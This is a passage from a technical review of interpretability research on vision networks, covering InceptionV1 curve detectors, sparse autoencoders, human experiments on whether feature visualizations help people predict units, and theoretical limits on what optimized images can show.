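Here b is a constant vector, *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active. Training minimizes the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the strengths, so most of them are zero for any given input. There are more directions than channels. In the example with three dog units, a successful autoencoder would find four directions, including (1, 1, 1) for cars.

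In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained such autoencoders on the network's first five layers. For mixed3b, Gorton used only the branch with 5 × 5 filters, which contains most of the curve detectors. The branch has 96 channels, and the autoencoder learned 768 directions.

The 2020 study had found that mixed3b had no dedicated detector for some curve orientations. Gorton tested the new features with the same kind of drawn curves. Some matched the known detectors, and others detected curves at several of the missing orientations. The network had apparently already represented those orientations, but across several channels.

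Gorton also examined unit 359, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one for both. Gorton suspected the third was an error and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. As the penalty rose, the combined feature became weaker and the two single ones stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that the features found depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

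The study shows why a shared network is useful, since without the 2020 results nobody would have known that any curve detectors were missing. The comparison required exactly the same network, but Gorton found that Lucent's copy differed slightly in one normalization step, which changed its behavior significantly.

Gorton described the work as a very early report based on examples. Later tests on all of mixed3b showed that many features are spread across branches, so an autoencoder trained on a single branch misses part of them. Curve features were among the most concentrated, with up to about 80% of their weight in the 5 × 5 branch.

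### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended the method to blocks mixed4a through mixed4e. Its autoencoders keep only the 32 strongest features for each input. In mixed4b, features associated with the 5 × 5 branch responded to animals in particular positions or facing a particular way. In mixed4d and mixed4e, features associated with that branch were more species-specific.

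Bozoukov also traced a possible circuit by removing a feature's activation vector and finding what changed most in the next block. In mixed4b, features for left-facing and right-facing animals both led to an animal feature in mixed4c, which had about 40% of its norm in the 5 × 5 branch. That branch has 64 of the block's 512 channels, so if the figure is a ratio of vector lengths, a random direction would have about 35% of its norm there. The link between blocks is therefore more informative than the percentage.

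*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on whether curve detectors are separate features. The team worked mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire and included Cammarata. Their method looks for small groups of directions instead of single ones. They first tested it on artificial data made from known shapes such as circles and spheres. It recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

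In InceptionV1, they found that the known curve detectors all read from one continuous curve manifold, a surface or line of activation vectors on which nearby points represent similar curves. In a simplified picture, the manifold is a circle, and a curve at angle θ has the position (cos θ, sin θ). A curve at 30 degrees is at (0.87, 0.5). A detector for 0 degrees outputs 0.87, one for 90 degrees outputs 0.5, and one for 45 degrees would output 0.97. Researchers could define a detector for any angle, so there is no correct number of curve detectors to find.

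The ten channels and Gorton's additional features do respond to curves, but given this result, they may be samples from a continuous range. The result also challenges the first claim of *Zoom In*, because the basic unit here is a group of directions with its own geometry.

Fel and colleagues then applied the method to the image generator SDXL and to DINOv3, a newer vision model, where they found manifolds for lighting and shadows. InceptionV1 therefore remains a test case, but mostly for checking new tools against well-studied results before using them on other models.

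No single network has replaced InceptionV1 as the shared test case. Much of the research has moved to language models, and *ESSI* lists sparse autoencoders trained on progressively larger models, from a single transformer block to Claude. The closest counterpart for testing methods is GPT-2, a small language model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* tests a newer method on GPT-2's ability to complete a range of years with a later year, because others had already worked out part of that mechanism.

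## 2020 to 2026: experiments on whether people learn from the images

By 2020 researchers had been making optimized images for more than a decade, but nobody had measured whether the images help people predict what a hidden unit does. That October, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the whole field relied too much on intuition. A striking picture can give people a strong feeling of understanding even if it misrepresents the network. Leavitt and Morcos asked researchers to make claims that an experiment could prove wrong, and to run controlled experiments with people when a method is meant to help them.

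One of their examples, taken from Huszár, shows how an optimized image can mislead. Suppose a neuron's activation measures how probable an image is as random static. If each pixel value varies around gray, the most probable single image is a plain gray square, so the optimizer produces that. But real static never looks like that, because with 150,528 values that each deviate from gray by about 1, nearly every static image lies about √150,528 ≈ 388 units from the gray square. The optimized image would therefore maximize the neuron's activation without showing what the neuron detects.

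### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues in Tübingen reported the first experiment in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw two ImageNet photographs, one that strongly activated an InceptionV1 channel and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the one that activated the channel more strongly. To help them choose, they also saw reference images for the channel, which were either optimized images made with the 2017 method or dataset examples. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

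| Experiment and reference images | Correct with optimized images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (10 people): nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment (23 people): nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment: one strongly activating | 65% | 73% |

Participants in the first experiment performed close to chance without reference images, so the optimized images helped. But photographs helped more, which surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included them only as a simple baseline. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

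People who knew convolutional networks did no better than lay people. Participants did about equally well on channels that the 2017 team had picked as easy to interpret and on randomly chosen ones, which is evidence against the suspicion that published images were selected to make the method look good. But the experiments had so few participants that they could have missed a modest difference in either comparison.

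The task may favor photographs because the two pictures participants choose between are also photographs. In the 2017 example of unit 6, the dataset examples suggested baseballs and the optimized image suggested stripes. If the strongly activating photograph also shows a baseball, a participant who has seen nine baseballs will choose correctly without knowing whether the unit responds to balls or to stripes. Borowski and colleagues replied that such explanations are meant to predict how units behave on natural images. That justifies the comparison as a test of prediction, but people can predict well from a correlation without knowing what causes the unit to respond.

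### Covering part of a picture

After reviewers and audiences commented on the first study, the group tested the 2017 claim that optimized images separate causes from correlations in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues reasoned that someone who knows what causes a response should be able to predict the effect of removing that cause. If a channel responds to dogs' heads, covering the head should reduce its activation much more than covering the grass.

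The study used photographs that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1. Each photograph had two copies, with a 90-by-90-pixel square covering a different part of each. In one copy the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. The study had 323 crowdworkers and more than 12,000 trials. Each worker saw only one kind of reference image, and the analysis used 50 workers per condition who had passed checks for attention and effort.

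| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Nine optimized images | 67% |
| Nine dataset examples | 66–67% |
| Five dataset examples and four optimized images | 66–67% |
| Dataset examples blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

People scored 60% without reference images because they could guess that the main object mattered. Always choosing the copy in which the most prominent object remained visible would have scored about 63%, as would always choosing the copy whose covered area had less contrast. Optimized images raised people's 60% score by 7 of a possible 40 points, and photographs raised it by practically the same amount. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, so lack of effort or expertise does not explain the low scores.

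This is good evidence that optimized images give people no general advantage in identifying causes, but weaker evidence about whether they help with fine distinctions. On InceptionV1's usual input of 224 by 224 pixels, the square covers 16% of the picture, so it will often hide both a dog's eye and much of its face. A participant who had learned from an optimized image that only the eye mattered would then gain nothing from knowing it. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that squares of a fixed size limit the test's precision.

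### InceptionV1 compared with later networks

Both studies used only InceptionV1. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the choice between two photographs for nine networks. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and two had learned from 400 million pictures instead of about 1 million. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units from over 1,900 people, and about 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks.

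With dataset examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. Larger networks did not have clearer units, even though they have more room to give each feature its own.

Dataset examples were more helpful than optimized images for every network in the comparison. The networks that classified most accurately tended to have the least helpful optimized images. Some of InceptionV1's lead with optimized images may be due to the years researchers had spent tuning the method on that network. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but could not revisit every setting. InceptionV1 also had good results with dataset examples, which tuning cannot explain.

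They then made the task harder for two networks, a ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP's method. Participants now had to choose between slightly less extreme photographs, with the strong one taken from the 99th percentile, so only one picture in a hundred activated the unit more. Accuracy with optimized images fell close to chance. It also fell sharply with dataset examples, and fell further when the photographs came from the 95th and 85th percentiles. An 80% score on the easy task therefore reflects knowledge of a unit's extremes much more than knowledge of its usual behavior.

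### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating photographs to choose from, and let E⁺ and E⁻ be the two sets of reference images. If *s* is the average similarity between a photograph and a set, the predicted probability of a correct choice is:

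p = sigmoid(α × {[*s*(q⁺, E⁺) − *s*(q⁺, E⁻)] − [*s*(q⁻, E⁺) − *s*(q⁻, E⁻)]})

Suppose the strong photograph has similarities of 0.6 to E⁺ and 0.3 to E⁻, and the weak one has 0.4 and 0.5. The two differences are 0.3 and −0.1, so the expression in braces is 0.4. If α were 5, the probability would be 0.88. A unit's score is the average probability over 20 such choices.

The researchers fitted α to 5% of the units that people had already rated. Across all these units, the scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data would allow. They also used the scores to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks, InceptionV1 and ResNet-50. As predicted, 236 new participants did better on the easy units than earlier participants had on random ones, and worse on the hard units.

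The program then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. InceptionV1 scored highest, which supports the team's 2018 impression that its units were unusually meaningful. Networks that classified more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5.

These scores used dataset examples as references, so InceptionV1's first place is not direct evidence about its optimized images. A high score requires only that a unit's most activating photographs look alike and differ from its least activating ones. Even an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to color.

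### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

Part of people's success in these experiments came from elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues repeated the choice between two photographs but replaced the strongly activating references with pictures from the middle of each unit's range. Although these pictures should have been almost useless, participants chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could still rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references.

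The effect changes comparisons between networks. ResNet-50 scored 83% in the 2023 study and the transformer 80%, but the transformer is further above its own baseline. The effect does not explain why photographs beat optimized images in the first experiments. Photographs still did better when Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating image, with no weakly activating references to use for elimination.

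*Sparks of Explainability* describes an experiment with 174 participants on MACO, a newer method of optimizing images that fixes the strength of each Fourier wave at a typical value for photographs. Participants chose the right photograph more often with MACO's images than with images made by the 2017 method. The experiment compared two versions of MACO only with the 2017 method and with no images, so it doesn't show whether MACO's images would help more than dataset examples.

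Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, asked 58 people to rate and describe images from their own method and from older ones. Participants' answers about what a class image showed were closer to the class name with VITAL than with the older methods. They also rated VITAL's images for hidden units as more similar to photographs that activate those units. But some of this similarity comes from the method itself, which makes each image by imitating the activations that such photographs produce in earlier layers.

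The method in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also did better than MACO in a small pilot study. Four people and two AI models rated sets of generated images for 100 features without knowing which method had made them. They judged how clearly the images shared a concept, but did not test whether the network responds to that concept.

Colin and colleagues also designed two tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The researchers tested features that sparse autoencoders had found in six vision transformers, and analyzed 13,400 responses from 377 people. The location score, where 50 is chance, was 86 for a transformer trained on labeled pictures and between 71 and 80 for four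 newer general-purpose models of similar size.

Participants describing features of DINOv2, one of the newer models, were the most confident, although that model had the lowest location score. This fits Leavitt and Morcos's warning about the feeling of understanding. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the optimized images, because participants always saw a MACO image together with nine dataset examples and heat maps.

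### What the tasks leave out

All the photographs participants judged came from ImageNet. Optimization could be most useful for finding behavior that a dataset does not reveal, such as the 2015 dog-face channel's response to flowers. Noticing the flowers in that channel's optimized images would not help a participant in an experiment that tests only photographs similar to the channel's strongest dataset examples.

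The tasks also cover little of a unit's ordinary range of activations. The 2023 study tested optimized images only down to the 99th percentile, because scores were already low at that level. Moderate activations matter because they are far more common than extreme ones and later layers use them too.

Researchers also use the images differently. In the 2021 study, crowdworkers spent about 4 to 9 seconds on each choice and had no other tools. A researcher may spend hours on one unit, compare optimized images with photographs, inspect its weights and design new test pictures. The experts in these studies knew more than the lay participants but did the same short task. None of these studies measured whether optimized images lead a researcher to better hypotheses over several days.

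### Natural science or user studies

Seven months before Leavitt and Morcos's paper, Olah and colleagues had argued in *Zoom In* for treating interpretability research as natural science, with falsifiable claims, instead of relying on user studies. On this view, an optimized image that is a poor explanation by itself can still be useful if it suggests a claim that researchers then test in other ways. A 2024 note on the *Transformer Circuits Thread* says that researchers trained in mature fields may expect established measurements too early. It argues that qualitative results should guide interpretability more, alongside quantitative work where appropriate, because the field still lacks agreement on its basic concepts.

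This is a reasonable defense of the curve detector research, which did not rely on optimized images alone, but a weaker one of publishing an image as the explanation of a unit, since no further test then catches a mistake. The claim that optimized images show causes better than photographs do can also be tested, and the 2021 experiment did not support it.

Leavitt and Morcos also wanted more specific claims about units. Finding neurons that respond to curves shows only that they exist. A stronger claim would be that switching off such neurons reduces accuracy on pictures of round objects, and that switching off the more selective ones reduces it more. Researchers should also test that claim against an alternative, such as that removing a direction spread over many neurons does more damage. Accuracy fell when the circuits team removed InceptionV1's curve channels, which shows that the channels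 matter, but a figure for overall accuracy cannot test either prediction.

An earlier study of theirs gave them another reason to doubt explanations based on single neurons. They had trained networks with a penalty on neurons that respond much more to some classes than to others, and the networks worked about as well without such neurons, sometimes better. This shows that a network may not need a neuron that is easy to describe, though it isn't direct evidence against curve detectors, which respond to a shape found in many classes.

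According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), research on causes and mechanisms now comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard, with hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. The paper argues that to find and correct faults in a network, researchers would also need stable units, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success. Even InceptionV1's curve detectors, its best-studied units, may not be stable if they are samples from a continuous range.

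## 2023 to 2026: whether the images reflect normal processing

In most experiments people learned less from optimized images than from photographs, but the experiments didn't show why. One possible reason is that a network processes an optimized image differently from a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), first posted in 2023. Been Kim, who had led the work on TCAV, was a co-author.

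"Don't trust your eyes" (2023) begins by showing that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimized images no longer match its behavior on natural images. Few people have a reason to do this, so the more important question is whether the same mismatch occurs in ordinary networks.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

If an optimized image explains how InceptionV1 recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats, such as units for paws. Geirhos and colleagues tested images optimized for class logits, because each logit is trained to detect a known class. They picked ten ImageNet classes at random, made ten optimized images for each, and compared them with photographs that the network classified correctly.

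For each pair of images, they took all the activations in a layer and computed Spearman's rank correlation. This measure ranks the neurons by activation for each image and compares the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For a layer with four neurons, the results might be:

| Image | Activations | Ranks | Correlation with the first cat photograph |
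|---|---|---|---|
| First cat photograph | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| Second cat photograph | 8, 2, 4, 1 | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0.8 |
| Airplane photograph | 1, 4, 0, 6 | 3, 2, 4, 1 | −0.4 |
| Optimized image for "cat" | 40, 2, 5, 30 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.2 |

Only the order counts, so the optimized image loses nothing by activating some neurons far more strongly than photographs do.

To put the numbers on a common scale, the researchers rescaled every layer so that the average correlation between photographs of the same class was 1 and the average between photographs of different classes was 0. In the example, the optimized image would score (0.2 + 0.4) / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.5.

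They did this for 138 layers and sublayers, the largest of which has 802,816 neurons. Comparing photographs from all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they used only the ten classes and a sample of the possible pairs.

The optimized images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that photographs of a class resembled its optimized images about as little as they resembled photographs of unrelated classes. The scores rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

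Most of the 138 layers belong to the nine main blocks, so the low scores probably continue to around mixed4d. Geirhos and colleagues accepted that an optimized image might differ from photographs in its simplest features. But the 2017 article had found parts of objects and complex concepts in the middle blocks, and a good optimized image for "cat" should activate the same features there as a photograph of a cat.

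The rise at the end is weak evidence of normal processing. Because the logits come directly from mixed5b, any image that raises the "cat" logit has to activate some of that layer's channels that support "cat".

### Why the scores might be low

A reviewer asked whether the optimized images scored low only because they were unlike the training data, so the researchers recomputed both comparison lines with photographs from two other datasets. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of the same classes, and NINCO has only objects outside the ImageNet classes. In both datasets, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than ImageNet photographs were to optimized images, except in the last few layers.

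This control is only partial because it compares unusual photographs with each other, while the original test compares an unusual image with ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also left open the possibility that optimized images are much further from the training data than NINCO's photographs are.

The measure may exaggerate the difference because it compares neurons instead of channels. The 802,816 values in the largest layer come from 64 channels at 112 × 112 positions. If an optimized image has a paw at the top and a photograph has one at the bottom, both activate the paw channel, but at different neurons. Such differences in position also lower the similarity between photographs, though probably by less, because photographers tend to center their subjects while optimized images often scatter the parts.

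The measure also gives every neuron the same weight. If only 1,000 of the 103,488 neurons in mixed4d affected the "cat" logit, an optimized image could activate just those and still have a low correlation with photographs, because the others respond to things like floors and sofas. Comparing only the neurons with the highest attribution to the class would be a more direct test.

The check also conflicts with the original reason for optimizing images, which was to separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds to grass, in a network trained on photographs in which cows always stand on grass. A realistic image of a cow on grass would pass the check even though the cow is irrelevant to the unit. They use this example to show that passing does not make an image trustworthy. An image of grass alone would be a better explanation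 but would probably score lower, so a low score doesn't always count against an image either.

None of this easily explains scores near 0 across so many layers, since an image with recognizable cat features should still resemble cat photographs more than an airplane does. The check is therefore good evidence that InceptionV1 processes these images unusually, but weaker evidence that the images are uninformative. For example, the atlas image that suggested the baseball test in 2019 was informative, though the program had optimized it to imitate activations from photographs, which may have kept it closer to normal processing.

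Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". This goes further than their evidence, which covers ten class logits in one network. Most of the images in the 2017 article and in the circuits research were for hidden channels, which the check did not cover. A channel in mixed3b has only a few layers before it, so there is less room for an unusual path.

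### Later checks

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports a larger version of the check on InceptionV1, with 1,751 photographs from 50 classes. Ordinary optimized images again correlated poorly with photographs of their class in most layers. The paper's own images, which start from a photograph and stay close to its activations in mixed3a, correlated much more strongly with photographs of their class, even more strongly than those photographs did with each other.

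Images can therefore score above the upper line. Exaggerating the features of a class can make an image more typical of that class than a real photograph, which also contains incidental things. Some of the improvement comes from starting with a photograph, but that alone was not enough. Without the penalty for changing the activations in mixed3a, the network's processing of the images drifted toward the unusual processing seen with ordinary optimized images.

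The paper warns that realistic images are not necessarily good explanations. An image may have to differ from the photograph to reveal a misleading cue, but the penalty discourages such differences.

Later networks can also misclassify the images generated to represent their classes. Görgün and colleagues used the 2017 Fourier method to make class images for five networks, then had each network classify its own images. The networks chose the intended class only 15.5% to 60.1% of the time, and ResNet-50 did so 21.3% of the time. This can happen because the search raises the intended class's logit without holding down the others. The researchers found that the images seemed to contain irrelevant features that misled the network.

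In 2026, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* still listed images that excite a unit without resembling photographs as a problem for the method. It added that the regularization researchers design to prevent this may introduce its own biases.

### Predicting a unit from its strongest image

Better regularization might produce images that pass the check, so Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether any method that searches for the strongest activation can guarantee understanding. They defined understanding a unit as being able to predict its activation for a new image.

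In their setup, a unit is a function *f* that turns an image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, into an activation between 0 and 1. The visualization provides the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and both activations. This assumption favors the method, because a real search may find only a local maximum. The viewer uses some rule to predict *f*(x) for every other image. The rule's error is its largest mistake on any image.

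A rule that always predicts the midpoint between the two activations is never off by more than half the difference between them. A visualization helps, in this sense, only if it allows a rule with a smaller maximum error.

A one-pixel image with brightness x shows why this can fail. Take two units:

*f*₁(x) = ReLU(2x − 1)
*f*₂(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x)

| Brightness x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
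| *f*₁(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| *f*₂(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a black pixel and a white pixel are a correct visualization of either one. The units differ at every brightness in between, but a viewer who sees only the visualization must make the same prediction for both. If the prediction at x = 0.5 is *p*, it is wrong by *p* for the first unit and by 1 − *p* for the second. One of these errors is at least 0.5, so no prediction rule has a smaller worst-case error than always predicting the midpoint, 0.5.

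Because of the flat parts, *f*₁ reaches its minimum at more than one point, and *f*₂ reaches its maximum at more than one point. Tilting those parts slightly would make each extreme unique and barely change the numbers.

The theorem extends this to images of any size. Whatever rule the viewer uses, and whatever function they start with, there is another function of the same kind with the same visualization for which the rule's error is at least half the range. This holds for five kinds of function:

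- functions in general
- neural networks
- neural networks that minimize their expected training loss
- piecewise affine functions, which consist of flat or evenly sloping pieces, as in networks with ReLU
- monotonic functions, which never change direction as the inputs increase

A second theorem shows that success can't be guaranteed even on the easier task of predicting whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. At x = 0.5, the first unit is at its minimum and the second at its maximum.

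### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

A viewer who knows more about the function can sometimes do better:

| What the viewer knows | Can a rule guarantee an error below half the range? | Can it always tell which extreme is closer? |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the function is one of the five kinds above | No | No |
| It is convex: its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points | Possibly, but never below a quarter of the range | No |
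| Its slope never exceeds a known limit *L* | Only if *L* is small enough | Only if *L* is small enough |
| It is affine, a weighted sum plus a constant, with several inputs | Not in general | Not in general |
| It is affine with one input, or constant | Yes, with no error at all | Yes |

In the one-pixel example, a limit of *L* = 2 allows both units. If *L* = 1.5, the activation at x = 0.5 must lie between 0.25 and 0.75, so a guess of 0.5 is wrong by at most 0.25. If *L* = 1, only the straight line from 0 to 1 is possible, and the viewer can predict every activation exactly. Ordinary classifiers probably have slopes much too steep for such predictions, since the tiny pixel changes in adversarial examples can change their output.

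The result for affine functions is surprising because they are simple. With two pixels that each range from 0 to 1, the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. The failure depends on limiting each pixel to a fixed range. If the image's norm is fixed instead, as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009, the optimized image is a scaled copy of the weights, and together with the minimum and maximum activations it determines the whole function. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularization could also make affine functions predictable.

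### Whether the worst case matters

The theorems show that visualizations cannot guarantee certain things, but they don't establish how often visualizations mislead people. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are realistic because ordinary training could easily produce such simple functions. But their proof for trained networks relies on training data chosen to fit the function. InceptionV1 was trained on ImageNet, and nobody knows how often that produces units like the two in the example, a question Geirhos and colleagues left open.

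The definition of error is also strict. It counts a mistake on random static as much as one on a photograph, although researchers mostly care about photographs.

People in the earlier experiments did better than chance with optimized images. The researchers reconcile this with the second theorem by arguing that a viewer's guesses can happen to be right for a particular unit, though the viewer cannot know this in advance. People's success on randomly chosen InceptionV1 channels suggests that their guesses are right for many of its units, at least for the extreme photographs in those experiments. The theorems also assume that the viewer has only the visualization, whereas researchers can check a guess by running the network on new images.

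If simple functions are easier to predict, people should find more linear units easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 InceptionV1 units for which they had human scores. They started with photographs that strongly activated each unit, optimized the images further, and measured how much the gradient changed direction from one step to the next. The gradient of a perfectly linear unit would not change direction.

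Units whose gradients turned less in the first few steps tended to have higher human scores, with a correlation of −0.36. The correlation was weaker over longer stretches of the optimization, and a second measure of linearity had almost no correlation (0.02). The researchers called the evidence preliminary.

### Whether dataset examples escape the problem

Dataset examples pass the processing check automatically because they are photographs. Geirhos and colleagues say that their theoretical results still extend to dataset examples, because the same ten photographs can activate two units most strongly even if the units respond differently to all the others.

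There is some evidence of this in ordinary networks. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which describes a program that labels neurons with words, shows photographs from different parts of a neuron's range. For the most interpretable neurons, the labels fit the top 0.1% of photographs well, but even for these neurons, many photographs from the top 1% and 5% showed quite different things.

Part of this is unavoidable. In a dataset with 1,000 equally large classes, each class makes up 0.1% of the photographs, so even a perfect detector for one class would have no matching photographs left beyond that 0.1%. The paper gives a similar explanation. Colors, which are much more common, stayed more consistent.

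Weaker activations also affect the network's output. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divided activations into five bands by strength and masked one band at a time. Masking a band changed between 9.7% and 13.8% of the network's predictions, depending on the band, while masking only the very strongest activations changed 12.9%. An explanation based only on the photographs that produce the strongest activations therefore leaves out much of what affects the output. Each weak activation may still have less effect than a strong one, because a band can contain many more activations than the extreme top.

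The theorems apply to people who look only at the extremes of a unit's range, not to researchers who sample photographs from the whole range.

### Exploration and confirmation

Despite these results, Geirhos and colleagues consider feature visualization a useful tool for analyzing hidden representations. They recommend it for exploration but not confirmation, and always together with other methods, including dataset examples. In their conference poster, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues also recommend using the images to generate hypotheses.

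*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), which cites the 2024 paper, gives similar advice about the bolder claim that a mechanism found in a model also exists in the scientific field the model was trained on. It recommends treating that claim as a hypothesis and testing it independently.

Geirhos and colleagues make a stronger recommendation for audits, that a regulator should not rely on optimized images from a network someone else trained, because the developer could have altered the network to make them misleading.

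## 2019 to 2026: feature visualization for newer networks

The 2017 recipe worked well on InceptionV1 but gives poorer images on many later classifiers, especially very deep convolutional networks and vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and uses attention to pass information between the patches.

### Why the 2017 recipe fails

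In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues used the 2017 method to make ten images for each of a vision transformer's 1,000 class logits, then averaged the strength of each frequency across the images. The images had far more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs. The researchers did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

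The 2017 recipe scales the frequencies so that low ones grow faster than high ones, but it does not limit the high ones. They can still catch up if a deep network's gradient is much stronger at high frequencies. Fel and colleagues suspect that the scaling stops working in very deep models, and they report that adding more random transformations does not help.

Feature visualization has partly worked on a vision transformer. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) optimized Fourier coefficients for three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Images from all four networks showed red and black spots for "ladybug" and orange wings for "monarch butterfly", but the transformer's images were more diffuse and lacked clear outlines. Zhu and Cangelosi judged the images by eye. Their published algorithm also omits frequency scaling. Without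 it, plain gradient ascent follows the same path on Fourier coefficients as on pixels, so the experiment may not be a fair test of the full method.

### Networks trained to resist adversarial examples

One solution changes the network instead of the search. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied networks trained with this objective:

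θ* = arg min E[max *L*(x + δ, y)], where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the weights, *L* for the loss, y for the correct label and δ for a small change to the image x. At each training step, the program searches for the small change that increases the loss most, then adjusts the weights to classify the altered image correctly.

Suppose photographs of dogs contain a fur pattern with a strength of 10 and a faint speckle with a strength of 0.1, and other photographs contain both patterns with the opposite sign. An ordinary network can use either pattern to tell the two groups apart. If ε is 0.5, a change to the image can turn the speckle from 0.1 to −0.4, which indicates the wrong class, but can reduce the fur only to 9.5. The robust network therefore learns to ignore the speckle. Its gradient no longer favors speckle, so gradient ascent produces fur without any regularization.

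Engstrom and colleagues trained ordinary and robust versions of ResNet-50 and maximized the activation of single units in the next-to-last layer. For the robust network, each unit produced the same recognizable pattern from different starting images, including noise. One unit added stripes and another added red limbs. The test photographs that most strongly activated a unit also contained its pattern. For the ordinary network, the results often resembled the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to make out.

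The researchers showed example images but did not score them or test them on people. They did measure a related property by altering one photograph until its activations in that layer matched those of an unrelated photograph. A tiny change was enough in the ordinary network, but the robust one required a change much larger than those used in training. This suggests that images with similar activations in a robust network usually look alike, which makes its optimized images more trustworthy.

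However, these images explain only the robust network. To apply the method to an existing classifier, researchers would have to retrain it, which changes what its units detect and usually reduces its accuracy.

### Facets of units in CLIP

OpenAI's CLIP learned from pictures and captions collected from the internet. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the last convolutional layer of its image encoder, using "neuron" to mean a whole channel. They found neurons that respond to a concept in photographs, drawings and written words. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, to comics, and to images of the word "spider". By comparison, a person detector in InceptionV1 responds to photographed faces but hardly to drawn faces or text.

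To show one facet of such a unit at a time, the team steered the search toward a chosen theme, such as faces, logos or text. They trained a linear classifier to separate pictures of the theme from other pictures by their activations in an earlier layer, then maximized:

*f*(*g*(x)) + wᵀ(*g*(x) ⊙ ∇*f*(*g*(x)))

Here *g*(x) is the list of earlier activations, *f* computes the unit's activation from them, w holds the linear classifier's weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The product in parentheses is the activation-times-gradient attribution from the 2018 interfaces.

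Suppose the earlier layer has activations of 2 and 3, both typical of text, so w is (1, 1). If only the first affects the unit, the gradient is (1, 0), and the second term of the objective is 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2. A simpler objective that added wᵀ*g*(x) would give 5, rewarding text that doesn't affect the unit. Goh and colleagues found that their version produced much better images.

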